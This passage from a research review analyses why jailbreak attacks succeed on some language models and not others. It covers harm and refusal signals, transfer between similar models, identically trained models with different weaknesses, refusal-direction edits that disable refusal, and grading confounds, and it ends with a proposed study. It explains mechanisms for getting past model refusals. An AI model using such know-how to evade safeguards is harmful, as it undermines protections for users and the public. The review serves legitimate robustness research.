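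Attacks that lower the harm signal more don't consistently succeed more often either. Placing the request among poems and other writing tasks lowered the signal more than almost any other attack did, but it had the lowest or nearly the lowest success rate of the 13 attacks on three of the four models. One role-play prompt lowered the signal less, yet succeeded on 96 per cent of requests with Qwen. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise the harm without this triggering a refusal, or that its training to follow instructions may outweigh the harm signal.

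This test is weaker because the harm signal was measured only on successful attempts. If an attack works whenever it pushes the harm signal below some threshold, every success would involve a large fall, whether the attack worked on 30 or 90 per cent of requests. The average fall among successes would then be a poor guide to the success rate. The lack of a link between the two is therefore evidence against harm suppression as a full explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Measuring the harm signal on failed attempts too would show whether there is a threshold and whether it differs between models.

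### Similar models share weaknesses

Comparing models' overall representations has given a clearer result than comparing how far they fall along one direction. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

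They measured similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect it. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in one model, then did the same in the other model. The similarity of the two models is the overlap between these sets of neighbours:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

Suppose the measure used three neighbours instead of 100. If the closest prompts to a given prompt are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 2, 3 and 4 in the other, the models share two of the four neighbours, a similarity of 0.5. This measure works for models with activations of different lengths because it depends only on which prompts lie close together.

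Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on another. They calculated an AUROC for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair. Highly similar pairs never had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so two models can share weaknesses without being similar. Similarity and transfer were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

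They also deliberately increased the similarity within three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless requests, and included some of the first model's own refusals so that it would still refuse. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, because models that are naturally similar often also share a developer, training data and safety methods.

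This supports the view that a jailbreak's success depends on how a model represents text, but it gives little support to any particular route past refusal. The similarity measure summarises a whole layer and doesn't separate harm, refusal and character. Transfer may also be strong simply because some attacks work on nearly every model and some requests are easy to get answers to. The AUROC pools all 33 strategies, so it could be high for a pair of models that still rank differently on a few attacks.

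### Identical training, different weaknesses

Two models can have different weaknesses even when their developer made the same choices in training both. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models that another group had pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. Each recipe had three base models with 1 billion parameters, which differed only in the random seed that sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.

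Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. That produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. They had each model answer 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each and recorded the share of coherent answers that were not refusals. Correlating these rates across prompts shows whether two models tend to fail on the same prompts, regardless of how often each fails overall.

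Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues compared the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones to estimate how reliable each model's rates were:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

For example, if both reliabilities are 0.95, a measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.77 / 0.95, or about 0.81. The corrected averages were as follows.

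| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

The correlation falls by 0.205 from the top row to the bottom. Repeating pretraining with the same recipe accounts for 84 per cent of that fall (0.173), and changing the data as well accounts for the rest. The order of the three averages was the same in all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the researchers also found a similar gap between the first two kinds of pair in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and after replacing the safety data.

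Models inevitably agree to some extent, because nearly all of them refuse blunt requests and fail against the strongest attack templates. Chang and colleagues removed this shared part from results on 1,212 prompts, which combined 91 templates with 300 requests, by estimating each template's strength and each request's difficulty in each model. They then compared what was left. The gap in agreement between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Pretraining runs therefore differ most in how they respond to particular combinations of template and request.

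Reusing the same seed did not fully reproduce a model's weaknesses. The researchers pretrained one base model twice more with its original starting weights and data order. The only differences were in hardware, software and small rounding variations from running many processors in parallel. Models built on these repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models built on different seeds and 0.985 for models built on the same run.

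These differences can change which attack looks best. When two models came from the same pretraining run, the most successful of the 91 templates on one was also the most successful on the other in 67 per cent of pairs. When they came from different runs of the same recipe, this fell to 27 per cent. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed on the second model in 2.2 per cent of cases within the same run and 25.3 per cent across different runs.

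These figures compare attacks on the same model, whereas a rank reversal is a change in the order of models from one attack to another. One order can change without the other. If two attacks succeed on 60 and 40 per cent of requests with model A, and on 20 and 30 per cent with model B, the more successful attack differs between the models, but B is more robust against both. If B's rates are instead 45 and 55 per cent, B is more robust against the first attack and A is more robust against the second. Such reversals are more likely between models with similar average robustness.

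The data recipe mattered more for how often models failed overall, accounting for 49 per cent of the variation in their average failure rates. The pretraining run accounted for 32 per cent and the order of safety training for 19 per cent. Even so, comparing two recipes using one randomly chosen model from each ranked the recipes in the wrong order in 23.4 per cent of comparisons, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

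The main weakness of the study is its automatic grader, which often misclassified refusals as compliance. It put the average failure rate at 52.8 per cent, while a check by human graders suggested about 27.8 per cent. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, and the results for models from the same run were still more alike than those for models from different runs. The grader measured only whether a model refused, so an answer that counted as a failure could still have been useless to an attacker.

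Chance probably can't explain the largest reversals in commercial models. On the prompts that broke one small model most often, a model from another run of the same recipe still failed about 93 per cent as often. The gap between 94 and 0 per cent on JailCon-CIT is far larger. Smaller reversals, however, may not result from any developer's decision. A chance difference in pretraining could affect how strongly a model represents harm or refusal, in which case the routes might still explain how the models differ.

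### Does the refusal signal track the differences?

Chang and colleagues looked for that difference inside their models. They computed a refusal direction for each model from plain requests. Directions from different pretraining runs were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.02. But the mechanism was similar, because after they rotated one run's activations to line up with another's, removing the other run's direction disabled refusal about 90 per cent as well, on average, as removing the model's own. Projections of the same prompts can therefore be compared across models, although the directions themselves can't be compared directly.

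For each pair of models from different runs, they calculated:

link = −correlation across prompts (difference in refusal projection, difference in non-refusal rate)

A high correlation means that where one model's refusal signal is unusually strong compared with the other's, that model is also relatively hard to break. After examining every layer in 12 models, the researchers chose the last prompt token at layer 13 of 16 and tested that choice on 72 new pairs from the 24 other recipes. The correlation was 0.575, so differences in the refusal signal accounted for about a third of the variation in how much the models differed in robustness. At layer 11, which the researchers had chosen before seeing any results, the correlation on these pairs was only 0.306.

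They also changed the signal to test its effect. On each prompt, they set one model's refusal projection to the level in a model from another run, relative to each model's own average and spread. They then measured how far the edited model moved towards the other model's pattern of failures:

closure = (correlation after the edit − correlation before) / (correlation within one run − correlation before)

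Closure is the share of the gap in correlation that the edit removes. If the edit raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.90, and models from one run have a correlation of 0.98, the closure is 0.08 / 0.16, or 0.5. The average over 12 tests was 0.49, so editing one number per prompt removed about half of the difference. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike, and making the edit at layer 11 had almost no average effect in the three pairs tested.

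Of these studies, this one comes closest to predicting which model will resist an attack. The researchers found the refusal directions using plain requests, and the directions still carried information about jailbreak prompts. But a constant gap between two models doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlation shows which prompts a model is relatively weak on, not which model is more robust. It also concerns single prompts in small models that share most of their training.

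The result also doesn't show how the attacks got past refusal. Layer 13 is close to the end of the network, where suppressed refusal, a failure to recognize harm, or a change of character could each have lowered the same signal. Chang and colleagues tried to measure harm separately, but in 71 of 75 pretraining runs their harm projection depended almost entirely on the last token of the instruction. Most of their harmful examples ended in a word, while most of the harmless ones did not. It is therefore still unknown whether the harm signal explains differences between runs.

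### Other reasons for a reversal

Several differences in testing can produce or exaggerate a rank reversal without any difference in how models guard the routes.

One factor is the attacker's access and budget, since a search can succeed more often on some models than on others. Fang and colleagues used the settings from each attack's original paper, so some attacks used far more text per request than others. This difference doesn't make it unfair to compare models under a single attack. But an attack that revises its prompt benefits from informative refusals, and some models may explain their refusals more fully than others.

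Grading errors can also change how models rank. Ball and colleagues scored each answer with two graders and kept the higher score. This gave the few-shot JSON attack a 100 per cent success rate on Llama 3 8B, although the model had only repeated the harmful question. Without a manual check, Llama 3 8B would have looked even weaker than MPT against this attack.

Companies can use separate filters to block prompts to a commercial model or answers from it. If a filter stops an attack, we learn nothing about the model's own refusal mechanism. Filters could create large gaps in measured robustness between a hosted model and one that researchers run themselves.

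Finally, small gaps between models may be noise. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points for one model and about 7 for the difference between two. On a test of that size, the 5.9-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 on sampling attacks could easily be noise, unlike the 94-point gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

### How far the findings reach

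The results for GPT-5.1 show that rank reversals also occur in large commercial models. It is much less certain that the internal explanation holds for these models, because outside researchers can't measure their activations. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and later models may have different weak points.

Angell and colleagues found that similarity and transfer were more closely related in larger open models, up to 70 billion parameters, which suggests that internal comparisons remain useful as models grow. But the comparison of repeated pretraining runs stops at 1 billion parameters. For the one recipe tested at three sizes, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.204, 0.211 and 0.171. That is too little evidence for a forecast about models hundreds of times larger.

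The main obstacle to testing larger models is the amount of computing required. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each of ten pretraining runs with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor. Frontier models receive much more safety training than these small models did, and many reason at length before answering. Either difference could make their weaknesses more consistent from run to run, or introduce new variation.

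### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study could start with the 150 small models and their repeated pretraining runs, then move to large open models whose robustness rankings are known to reverse between attacks. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-14B would be a good pair, because researchers can inspect both and JailCon-CIT succeeded on 0 per cent of requests with GPT-OSS-120B and 100 per cent with Qwen3-14B.

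Every model should receive the same attack prompts, so that none looks robust only because the search for a working prompt failed. The researchers would sample the same number of answers from each model, with no external filters, and have people check a portion of the grades without knowing which model wrote each answer. As controls, they would add harmless requests in the same formats and a separate test of whether each model can decode the disguised requests.

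The researchers would then measure three signals on each prompt: harm at the end of the instruction, refusal where the answer begins, and distance from the assistant character. They would choose the layers using plain requests and a few attack families, publish those choices, and measure the signals relative to each model's own harmless average. One formula, the same for every model, would convert the signals into a predicted success rate:

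predicted success = f(harm signal, refusal signal, character signal)

The researchers would test the formula on attack families that they had kept out of all these steps. For each pair of models and each new family, the formula would predict which model is more robust. The researchers would compare these predictions with a simple forecast based on the known attacks' average success rate against each model. That forecast ranks two models the same way for every family, so it is wrong whenever a new family reverses their order. If the internal signals predicted these reversals much better than chance, they would explain differences between attack families that general robustness can't.

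Predicting the ranking would not show which signal caused it. To find out, the researchers would take two models whose order reverses between attacks and transplant one signal at a time from one to the other, as Chang and colleagues did with refusal. Because weakening refusal can make almost any model comply, they would need to repeat the edit with values from the wrong prompts and with signals from other attacks as controls. If Qwen3-14B began to resist JailCon-CIT when given the harm signal from GPT-OSS-120B, but not when given the character signal from that model, that would be good evidence that the two models differ in how well they recognise harm in this attack.

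The routes would fail the test if the signals predicted success within each model but not how models rank on new attacks. They would also fail if rankings reversed as often among models from repeated pretraining runs as among models from different developers, and the signals could not predict either kind of reversal. The most informative result might be that the refusal signal predicts most reversals and the other two signals add nothing. That would mean the models differ in refusal, and researchers would have to look earlier in the network to find out why.
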